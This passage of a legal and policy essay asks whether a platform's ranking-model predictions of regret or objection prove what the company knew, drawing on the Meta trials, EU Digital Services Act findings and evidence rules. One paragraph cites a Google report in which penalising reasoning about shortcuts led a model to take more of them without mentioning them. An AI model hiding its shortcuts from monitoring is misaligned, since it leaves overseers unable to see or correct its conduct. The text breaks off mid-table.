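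Besbes and colleagues compare this with a system that starts by offering one popular and one niche item and learns from the user's choice. Under this alternative, when the platform plans for the long run, the average benefit to users is 53% higher and engagement is only 0.12% lower. Users of the engagement-maximising system have nothing to report or regret, because each picked the best item on offer. The system would correctly predict zero regret, even though the minority went without the videos they would have liked most.

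## Does a prediction show that the company knew?

A prediction that no employee has read is poor evidence that a company knew it was harming people. It may be better evidence that the company should have known, or that it didn't look, and some claims require only that.

### What a company must have known

Suppose Ines's video app has a model, trained on surveys, that predicts how likely viewers are to regret watching a clip the next day. Over the spring, it predicted an average 45% chance of regret for the diet clips the app showed to women under 20, and 20% for everything else they watched. (These figures are invented.) The app logged every prediction, but nobody has ever calculated the averages. Whether the log helps Ines's lawyer depends on the legal claim.

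| Claim | What the company must have known | Possible use of an unread prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It knew or should have known of the risk | To show that it could easily have found out |
| Punitive damages in California | A senior manager knew of the danger and disregarded it | Almost none |
| False advertising in California | It knew or should have known that a statement was misleading | To show that a simple check would have revealed the problem |
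| Unfair competition in California, for a deceptive practice | Nothing | To show that the statement was untrue |
| Risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act | Nothing about actual harm, but it must look for risks | To show what it failed to examine |

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff can rely on the fact that a careful company would have known about a danger, even if nobody at the real company did. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge.

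How hard a careful company must look depends partly on the cost of looking. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, when he had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board. Skipping a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the resulting loss. The same reasoning can apply to a company's own data. Suppose it would take $20,000 of staff time to compute the averages for diet clips, and there is a 5% chance that they would reveal a problem the company could fix, preventing $5 million of injury. The expected benefit is $250,000, so a careful company would look. If the log held only predicted skips, the chance of learning anything so serious might be 0.1%. The expected benefit would then be $5,000, and the company could reasonably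 leave the log alone.

The psychologist's memo would change this calculation. A warning from one of its own researchers that diet clips make some young women feel worse gives the company good reason to think the chance is higher than 5%, and it can easily check by using the log. The memo and the unread log together are therefore better evidence of constructive knowledge than either alone.

Punitive damages are harder to win. Under California's civil code, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud, and if the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that state of mind. An unread log can't show what such a person was thinking.

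In a deception case, the prediction may be most useful as evidence that a statement was untrue. Suppose the app's help page assures parents that young people rarely regret what they watch. If the model is calibrated, an average prediction of 45% contradicts that, though it wouldn't contradict a page that didn't mention regret. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, it is generally enough that the public was likely to be deceived, whatever the company knew. The state's False Advertising Law applies only if the company knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the statement was misleading. Making a public claim about regret without checking its own regret model would suggest that the company didn't take reasonable care.

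The California Attorney General's Office (2026) accused Meta of breaking both laws, as well as COPPA, the federal law on children's data.

### Can a company know what no employee has read?

A company has no mind, so courts usually attribute to it what its employees learn at work. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew, so the bank could be guilty of failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals even if no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to let the government prove a knowing fraud by combining facts that innocent employees had known separately. In both cases, a person knew each fact, but nobody knew the 45% figure in the app's log.

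One argument for still treating a prediction as the company's knowledge is that the company acted on it. If a bank's computer detects that Ines's account is overdrawn and charges her a fee, the bank can hardly claim it didn't know her balance just because no clerk looked. The video app similarly used its predictions to decide which clips to show her. And if companies could avoid knowing something by automating the decisions that depend on it, they would have a good reason to automate the decisions they least wanted to know about.

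The comparison with a bank balance has a weakness, because a prediction is an estimate that may be wrong rather than a record of what happened. If Facebook's main model scored 500 posts just once for each of two billion people, with ten predictions per post, it would make ten trillion predictions. If each one counted as something the company knew, the company would know many things that were false and some that contradict each other, like the two assessments that OpenAI's systems allegedly gave of the man whom ChatGPT called sane.

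In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court considered what a company knows through its software. B2C2 used software to trade cryptocurrency automatically on Quoine's exchange. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when the software detected too few orders in the market. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange triggered the fallback, and the software sold ether for about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that B2C2 could not keep the money if B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake.

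No one at B2C2 had watched the trades happen. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore examined what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the software, and up to the time of the trades. They found that he had not set the price to exploit a mistake, so B2C2 won on that point. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

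In Ines's case, a court that followed the majority would ask what the engineers knew when they built the regret model and chose its weight. They knew that some people regret some videos, but probably nothing about diet clips or young women. Lord Mance's approach would help Ines more, because the court would ask what an honest employee would have concluded from the averages. Neither approach fits her case neatly, because the judges were deciding a contract dispute over software that followed rules its author had written. A ranking model learns its rules from data, so its engineers can't foresee most of its predictions.

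The US Supreme Court has been reluctant to infer much from recommendations. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had knowingly helped the group, partly by recommending its posts. The court unanimously rejected the claim and described the recommendation algorithms as "agnostic" about the nature of the content. That fairly describes a prediction head for watch time, but it fits a regret model less well, because a company builds a regret model to distinguish videos people are glad they watched from videos they regret watching.

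A single score that nobody read probably shouldn't count as the company's knowledge. The decision to build the model is different, because people made it and can be asked why. A summary of the predictions that reached an employee is different too. Before a company launches a regret model, an engineer normally tests it and reports how it performed for different kinds of video and user. That report might contain the averages Ines's lawyer wants, and someone would have read it.

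### Getting a prediction admitted as evidence

Ines's lawyer could offer the 45% figure for two purposes. To prove that young women probably regretted the clips, she would have to show that the figure is reliable. To prove that the company had a warning, she would have to show that somebody there received the figure, but not that it was right. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that, under the current federal rules, a statement offered to prove a person's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it.

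The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, wants to drop the separate category of "conditional" relevance from the rules. Under its draft, the lawyer would still have to show that a jury could reasonably find the evidence made some disputed fact more or less likely. The new wording would presumably not make an unread warning any better as proof of what an executive knew.

When the lawyer offers the figure as a reliable estimate, the rules depend on who presents it. If an expert witness relies on the model, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires proof that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it properly. The rules are less clear if an ordinary employee prints out the predictions. In August 2025, the rules committee published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert.

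Some commenters thought courts had no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, had argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that machines can mislead a court in ways of their own, and that opponents need ways to test them, such as access to the software before trial. For Rule 707 she suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That phrase would cover the model's 45%, which is a conclusion, but not a log of Ines's taps, which only records events.

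The committee's redraft defines "artificial intelligence" as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A feed's ranking model closely fits that definition. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert. A draft note lists questions for the judge, including whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the output can be reproduced. Validation studies showing a low error rate might be enough even if nobody can explain how the model reached its result. For Ines, the most useful study would compare predictions with survey answers from young women who watched diet clips, since a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong for one group, as TikTok's was.

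Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues instead that courts should treat statements by an AI as hearsay, according to the article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay rules generally stop a witness from repeating what somebody else said in order to prove that it was true, but they have many exceptions. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model. If courts adopted Bellin's approach, the company could object that its model's predictions are hearsay. But a party generally can't use the hearsay rule to exclude its own statements or those its employees make as part of their work, and Ines's lawyer could argue that the company's model belongs in the same category. Bellin's abstract doesn't discuss this argument.

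Rule 707 isn't close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee decided against a second round of public comment and sent the redraft to technical and legal experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the rule at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The delay may matter little in a large case against a platform, because both sides would hire experts and Rule 702 would apply.

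### The 2021 leaks and the first two verdicts

The public argument about what Meta knew began with documents employees had written. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal material, and the Wall Street Journal published a series of articles about it, including one headlined "Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls". According to an internal slide, 32% of teenage girls said that Instagram added to their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their bodies. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems studied, girls who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

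The slide reported a survey. Haugen's documents did discuss the sharing prediction in the formula for "meaningful social interactions", but it didn't forecast how anyone would feel. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the newspaper articles led the state attorneys general to investigate Meta.

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury returned the first verdict, finding that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. It set a penalty of $375 million, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and adopt new safety measures. The state had sued under a consumer law that covers misleading statements "knowingly made", and New Mexico's courts have read that phrase to include statements a company should have known were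 misleading.

Jurors in New Mexico and Los Angeles saw executives' emails, internal presentations and staff studies, including surveys, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. Engagement predictions came up in New Mexico through testimony about how Meta's system works, not through a log of what it had predicted for individual users.

On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

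California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that Kaley's lawyers relied heavily on comparing Mark Zuckerberg's public statements, including testimony to Congress, with internal documents, emails and message chains. This was a sensible choice for a case with punitive damages, because an email that Zuckerberg had answered could show what the company's most senior officer knew. Predictions that nobody had read could not have replaced that evidence, no matter how many there were.

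Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. Meta's public reply is that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That argument is about cause and would not help Meta against the claim that it knew of a risk.

### The states' trial in Oakland

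The trial that opened on 18 August came closest to a ruling on what Meta knew. *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued that the company knew its apps were dangerous to children and misled the public about it. The court had also allowed claims that Meta failed to warn young users and their parents about known risks, according to *Three years after filing, bipartisan trial begins against Meta for addictive features* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). An advisory jury of eight heard the evidence, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was to decide the case.

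The states began with documents about Meta's aims. In a 2016 email, an employee described the "overall company goal" for Instagram as "teen time spent". A study called "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones" found that people who start using the apps younger are more likely to stay. These documents are good evidence of what Meta wanted, but a company can want teenagers' time without knowing that it harms them.

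The best evidence about harm came from surveys. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports a 2021 survey that asked 13- to 15-year-olds about one week on Instagram. In that week, 27% had witnessed bullying, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm. The states also showed the court an email in which Arturo Béjar described to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, the gap between the low prevalence of harmful content that Meta reported and the harm that young people described in his research. The email is strong evidence for a deception claim because it shows that a senior executive received figures that conflicted with the company's public ones.

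A prediction could create the same conflict. If Meta's survey-trained models had predicted that 13% of young teenagers would report unwanted advances while its public reports suggested such things were rare, the states could have compared the two. They would still have needed something like Béjar's email to show that anyone at Meta had noticed.

Both sides used another survey, in which one in five teenagers said they felt worse after using the apps and 41% felt positive. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, said there was "no dispute" that some users struggle, but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use and lower wellbeing. Since Meta conceded that some users struggle, evidence that it knew this would have added little to the states' case. The states had to show that Meta knew, or should have known, that its apps were contributing to the distress. A prediction of distress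 wouldn't show that, though an experiment such as Project Mercury would come closer.

According to MLex (2026), the states showed the jury on 25 August that few teenagers used Instagram's safety tools and that teenagers were more likely than adults to see harmful content. They also presented a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical information about teenagers' safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. If the complaint was accurate, Mosseri may not have known what had been removed, but the employees who wrote the material and the lawyers who redacted it did. A court could therefore find that the company knew without finding that Mosseri did. An unread prediction is harder to attribute to a company, because no employee ever knew it.

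Meta settled the next day. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal quickly but raised concerns about how the company was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement requires an independent audit of the new safety features. Because Meta settled, the court never decided whether the company knew its apps were harming children.

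Published accounts of the three trials describe no exhibit in which a model predicted that a particular user would regret something, become distressed or come to harm. The nearest examples are Meta's estimates of users' ages, the testimony in New Mexico about predicted engagement, and a column name in Instagram's survey slides that suggests a model scored posts for negative social comparison. There were millions of documents, so a prediction of harm could be among those nobody has described.

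Lawyers had good reason to prefer emails and surveys. An email has an author, a recipient and a date, so it can show who knew what and when, and a jury can understand it without an explanation of calibration. Adam Raine's parents have relied on a model's scores more than any other plaintiffs have, in their suit against OpenAI. The suit has not produced a verdict.

### Europe's duty to look

European regulators can bring a case without proving that a company knew of any harm. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that arise from the design and use of their services, including harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take effective measures against them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. The negligence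 would lie in failing to carry out these duties, so a company can't defend itself by saying that it never assessed the risks.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says that, in its risk assessment, TikTok "disregarded important indicators of compulsive use of the app", such as how long minors spend on it at night and how often users open it. The Commission had examined TikTok's internal data as well as its risk reports.

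These indicators are counts of behaviour that any platform has in its logs. TikTok could count the children watching at two in the morning without a model of distress. The Commission also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that parents needed time and skill to use its parental controls.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. It had already covered the subject to some extent in its risk reports. Isola, in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, found that TikTok's 2023 report had no category for excessive use, but that its 2024 report, which came a few months after the Commission opened its investigation, had one for online wellbeing. TikTok's measures included a default limit of 60 minutes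 a day for minors.

The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta on 10 July. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded "available information" about minors' use at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented".

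Meta's risk reports contain a partial defence. According to Isola, the company explained that it had not listed wellbeing as a separate risk because all the problems it assessed could affect health, and that it considered these effects when rating severity. That is a reasonable way to organise a report, but Isola found that the reports never analysed the effects of designs that drive engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) instead criticises the Commission. It calls the legal basis of the finding against Meta "contestable" and says the announcement is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

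If a platform has a calibrated model of regret, the model's predictions are arguably "available information" too. The Commission has not said so, and its findings don't mention such a model. But its reasoning about night use would extend to one fairly easily, because the company already holds the numbers, they bear on wellbeing, and a risk assessor could ask for the averages. The failure of anyone at Ines's company to look at the 45% would then be part of the case against it. Predicted skips would support this argument much less, since a careful assessor might reasonably think they had little to do with health.

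A third finding, on 6 November, comes closer to the objections that ranking models predict. It concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender, as the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls it. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok may repeatedly recommend similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image because of how a user reacted to earlier ones, and the Commission found that the company had not properly assessed or reduced this risk. *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026) describes how a user who taps "not interested" under a weight-loss video may keep getting more on the subject.

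A user's dismissal of a clip is firmer evidence than a prediction that she will dismiss it, because she has actually objected. If Ines dismissed a diet clip and TikTok kept showing her more, an investigator would want to know whether the predicted chance of another dismissal rose after the first. If it did, the value formula gave her objection too little weight. If it didn't, the model failed to learn from her objection, and TikTok would find it harder to present the dismiss button as a safeguard.

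All three findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing before it decides whether to confirm them.

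## Would companies stop making the predictions?

Companies would probably keep predicting hides and reports, because those predictions help hold people on their apps, but they might stop saving the predictions. They would be more likely to drop a model that predicts regret, since it probably brings in less money and would give a plaintiff more evidence.

### Which predictions a company would give up

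If the company behind Ines's video app expects courts to accept its predictions as evidence, it could decide not to train a regret model, or train one and delete the output. It could ask users a milder question and call the result an "interest score". It could also have its lawyers commission any analysis of the predictions, hoping to keep it confidential.

A company that cared only about profit would compare what each practice earns with what it adds to the expected cost of lawsuits. The yearly figures below are invented.

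| Practice | Business benefit | Added legal cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict "not interested", delete predictions after a day | $30.0m | $0 | +$30.0m |
| Predict "not interested", keep predictions for three years | $30.5m | $2.0m | +$28.5m |
| Predict regret | $1.0m | $8.0m | −$7.0m |

Given these numbers, the company keeps the prediction head, deletes the log and drops the regret model. It loses little by deleting the log because a ranking model learns from what users did, not from its own old predictions. LinkedIn starts training with three weeks of impressions, so a company could give a credible engineering reason for keeping little more than that.

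Companies have a business reason to keep making some of these predictions. Meta's survey-trained model for Reels, for example, raised engagement. Meta also tells advertisers that its auction multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated chance of the desired action, then adds a quality measure that depends partly on whether people hide the ad. A company that stopped learning from hides would therefore be worse at selling ads. There is less reason to think a regret model would be profitable, since answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve Meta's forecasts of next-day visits.

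A legal duty to look for risks can reverse the calculation. If the app's worldwide turnover is $2 billion, the maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act is $120 million. Suppose that having no measure of regret raises the chance of that fine by 10 percentage points. Going without one then costs the company an expected $12 million a year, more than the $7 million it would lose by using a regret model. The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta make such a fine more plausible, although the Commission faulted those companies for disregarding data they already had.

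### What happened to research at Meta

Meta faced a similar choice about its research in 2021. On 15 September, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram and teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg asked senior executives whether Meta should change how it studied "social issues". He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked "surprisingly well for them". His email became public through New Mexico's lawsuit, according to a Verge article reposted as Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* objects that Apple has much less to study because it doesn't run a social network.

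The executives considered options ranging from central control of sensitive research to disbanding the teams and outsourcing the work when needed. They chose central control. Two of them had argued for continuing at least some of the research. David Ginsberg thought the research was important for a good product, whatever its value to society. Javier Olivan called it the responsible thing to do, but suggested limiting it to areas with "some clear degree of correlation" between a problem and the use of Meta's products. That rule would be awkward to follow, because a company often needs the research to find the correlation.

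The email is good evidence that Meta's chief executive saw an advantage in not studying harm. But he was worried about leaks and bad press, and the company stopped well short of the most extreme option. Meta's spokesman said the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research".

Two former Meta employees, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, give a much worse account of what followed. In September 2025, they told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality (*Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, The Star, 2025). In written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025) alleged that lawyers reviewed all research on "sensitive" subjects at every stage. He said he was often told that whole studies could not go ahead because having the knowledge would be "risky" for Meta.

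A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites whistleblowers' exhibits containing a more specific restriction, which barred researchers surveying teenagers from asking questions that might lead the teenagers to discuss "dieting or body image concerns". If Ines's app had such a rule, it could not collect the answers it would need to predict how diet clips affect teenagers.

These remain allegations, and Meta has denied curtailing research. They also mainly concern virtual reality. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether Sattizahn's work was relevant to the states' case about Instagram and Facebook, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

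Meta also did research that a company-wide ban of this kind would have prevented, such as its 2023–24 study of teenagers' body image and "eating disorder adjacent" content. By then, the 2021 leaks had happened and Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

Meta has also let outsiders publish research on its platforms. Academics worked with Meta's staff on experiments around the 2020 American election, and neither the staff nor the company could restrict the findings, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023). One result was that people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Michael Wagner, who observed the project from outside, judged the work trustworthy but called it "independence by permission", as he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.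 Meta could refuse the next such project.

The company's papers may have changed subject. In 2019 its researchers published a study of problematic use, while the newer papers on survey-trained models cover users' interests and intention to return. According to a CNBC article quoted by Currier, Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Frances Haugen's leaks. But a handful of papers can't establish a trend, and the company may have continued measuring in private. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found a gap between platforms' internal data and their European risk reports, which suggests that legal pressure might reduce what companies publish well before it reduces what they measure.

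Companies have so far kept making these predictions. X's alternative ranking model predicted one kind of objection in September 2025, and its 2026 model predicted four. X published the weights on those objections in August 2026, five months after the first verdicts against Meta. Meta's June 2026 description of Reels still lists the chance that a user will hide a video. This is only modest evidence against the strongest version of Mike Masnick's warning, because X was not a defendant in those trials and no court has yet punished a company based on a predicted objection.

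### Can lawyers keep the results out of court?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. If it also covered research that lawyers had commented on, a company could study harm with much less legal risk. American courts have disagreed about how far the privilege protects Meta.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read four internal documents in which Meta's researchers relayed lawyers' advice. According to her order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, two concerned advice to remove parts of research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. Another concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023,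 when Meta was already facing related lawsuits.

Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause, which is a fairly low standard of proof. She wrote that whether Meta had actually engaged in misconduct was "not a question before the Court". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and denied that anyone had deleted or destroyed findings.

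Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta's position on privilege, summarises their reasons. The federal court looked at sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had not considered, and found that versions of the research from before and after the advice still existed. The Los Angeles court held that the privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that rule, a lawyer could advise the video app not to build a regret model, and Ines might never learn why it hadn't built one.

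An appeals court left Williams's order in place in July 2026, but it decided only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Another judge could still take the California view.

In August, Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the protection in a different way. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which the privilege doesn't cover. She added that even when a lawyer's message is privileged, a researcher could testify about what a report contained before the lawyer asked for changes. In May, a magistrate judge in the same litigation had reached a similar compromise over a slide deck. He kept the lawyers' messages confidential but ordered Meta to hand over other versions of the deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

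None of these rulings involved a model's predictions, but their reasoning suggests that sending a lawyer a copy of a prediction log would not protect it from disclosure. The app makes the predictions to rank what appears in a feed, which is a business purpose. An analysis that lawyers commission for a lawsuit has a better claim to protection. The company might therefore have to hand over every prediction it had saved for young women while keeping its own calculation of the 45% average confidential. Ines's lawyer would then have to pay an expert to recalculate the average.

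### When a high score carries a penalty

Suppose a regulator fines the app for every viewing with predicted regret above 50%. Out of 10,000 viewings, the model predicts a 70% chance of regret for 2,000 and a 20% chance for the other 8,000. The predicted total is 3,000 regrets, with 1,400 in the first group and 1,600 in the second.

The company could avoid every fine by installing a worse model that predicts 30% for all 10,000 videos, because no prediction would exceed 50%. The new model would pass a simple calibration check, since its predictions also imply 3,000 regrets. But the app could no longer identify which 2,000 videos to move down the feed, so the rule meant to protect Ines would make her feed worse.

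A company could also lower the predicted regret by changing the survey. If the app showed its question as soon as a video ended instead of the next day, reported regret might fall from 30% to 18%. A model trained on the new answers would correctly predict 18%, but people would not be sleeping any better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

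Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A regret model is comparable in one respect, because hiding conduct can be easier than stopping it if the penalty attaches to disclosure. But Google's penalty changed the model directly through training, whereas a fine would change a regret model only if people at the company decided to alter it, and a court could ask them why.

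A regulator can reduce this problem by basing penalties on an independent survey of regret, and using the company's predictions only to work out where the regret comes from. The company then has some reason to keep its model accurate.

### Protecting research, as in aviation

Legislatures could keep good-faith research from being used in court. An American rule with a similar purpose already exists, Federal Rule of Evidence 407. If a company makes its product safer after an injury, the plaintiff generally can't use the change to prove that the company had been negligent. If Ines's app added a penalty for predicted regret after she fell ill, the rule would probably keep that change from being used to prove negligence, but it wouldn't cover a memo from before her illness.

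A law that kept such memos out of court would encourage companies to write them, but it could also have excluded much of the states' evidence against Meta. One compromise would protect a company only if it promptly gave the finding to a regulator and acted on it. The psychologist's memo would then help the app's defense if the company had changed the feed; otherwise, Ines could use it as evidence.

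Aviation has tried something like this for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the pilots at TWA.

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of such incidents to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can't use these reports to punish the people who sent them, except after an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation some other way, it usually waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days.

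A second aviation programme is closer to a prediction log. Airlines can collect data automatically from routine flights under an FAA-approved plan, and the FAA promises not to use the data to penalise them unless the conduct was criminal or deliberate.

This protection is harder to justify for social media. A pilot who flies too low is also in danger and gains nothing from the mistake. The video app may earn money from the extra hour Ines spends on it, and its engineers choose the weights deliberately, so even aviation's rule might not protect it. A plane crash is also obvious, and investigators can study it whether or not anyone volunteered a report. If Ines's distress score rises from 4 to 14 over a spring, perhaps nobody outside the company will notice, and the company's research could be the only evidence.

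The aviation rules also restrict the regulator without preventing injured passengers from suing. They protect pilots and airlines for what they volunteer, but airliners must also carry flight recorders. A law that protected platforms for what they volunteer without requiring them to keep records would copy only part of that system.

### Duties to measure and to keep records

A government could require platforms to ask a random sample of users about regret, with fixed wording and timing, and publish the results. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments but does not require this measure. ECNL (2026), a European non-profit law centre, found that the assessments it reviewed were each over 100 pages long but lacked the detail to answer some of ECNL's central questions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* recommends "metrics-driven statements of risk" instead of lists of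 safety features.

Meta's settlement with the American states will give an auditor access to relevant company data, systems and staff. The access covers only nonprivileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), so Meta still has some reason to put sensitive research under its lawyers' direction. The settlement also leaves individuals and school districts free to sue, and they could use anything the company records against it.

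Deleting predictions is the easiest way for companies to keep them from being used as evidence, and a rule that fixed how long companies must keep them would address this directly. A company of Facebook's size could easily afford the storage. If Ines sees 200 posts a day, and the app saves ten predictions for each at four bytes apiece, a year of her predictions takes up about 3 megabytes. For two billion users that comes to about 6 petabytes, not counting dates and labels.

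Privacy is a better objection. The log would hold years of guesses about what upsets or tempts each user, and a thief or a government might want it. Keeping predictions for only one user in a thousand would reduce the danger, but Ines would almost certainly not be in the sample.

American companies already have to preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-search website to start saving data its servers had held only briefly in memory. An order like that comes after a dispute has begun, too late to recover what the app predicted for Ines in the spring. A retention rule also wouldn't produce predictions from a regret model the company never built.

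Outside surveys don't depend on what the company builds or keeps. Researchers can recruit people by post or telephone and ask them about regret and distress for years, and no platform can stop them. Linking the answers to what people saw on the platform is harder. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a browser extension, but platforms can obstruct such extensions. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using one to study political advertising with volunteers' help, saying they had broken its rules on collecting data.

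A law could let users donate their own feed histories and saved predictions to approved researchers, who would match them with the survey answers. If the company then softened its own questions or made its own model less accurate, the regret that the researchers measured would not change.

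## How an audit could use the predictions

With the right access, an auditor could use a company's predictions to estimate how much regret a feed causes and how much the company would have had to give up to reduce it. The auditor would need to survey users independently and rerun the feed with different weights. Meta's settlement with the American states and the EU's Digital Services Act each provide some of this access, but neither clearly provides all of it.

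### Seven steps

Researchers and companies have carried out most parts of the procedure below separately, but nobody appears to have published an audit that combines them to test predicted regret.

| Step | Data needed | Finding it could support | How a company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every prediction head and classifier | Code, model settings, names of logged columns | Which bad reactions the company predicts | Omit another team's model, or call predicted regret an "interest score" |
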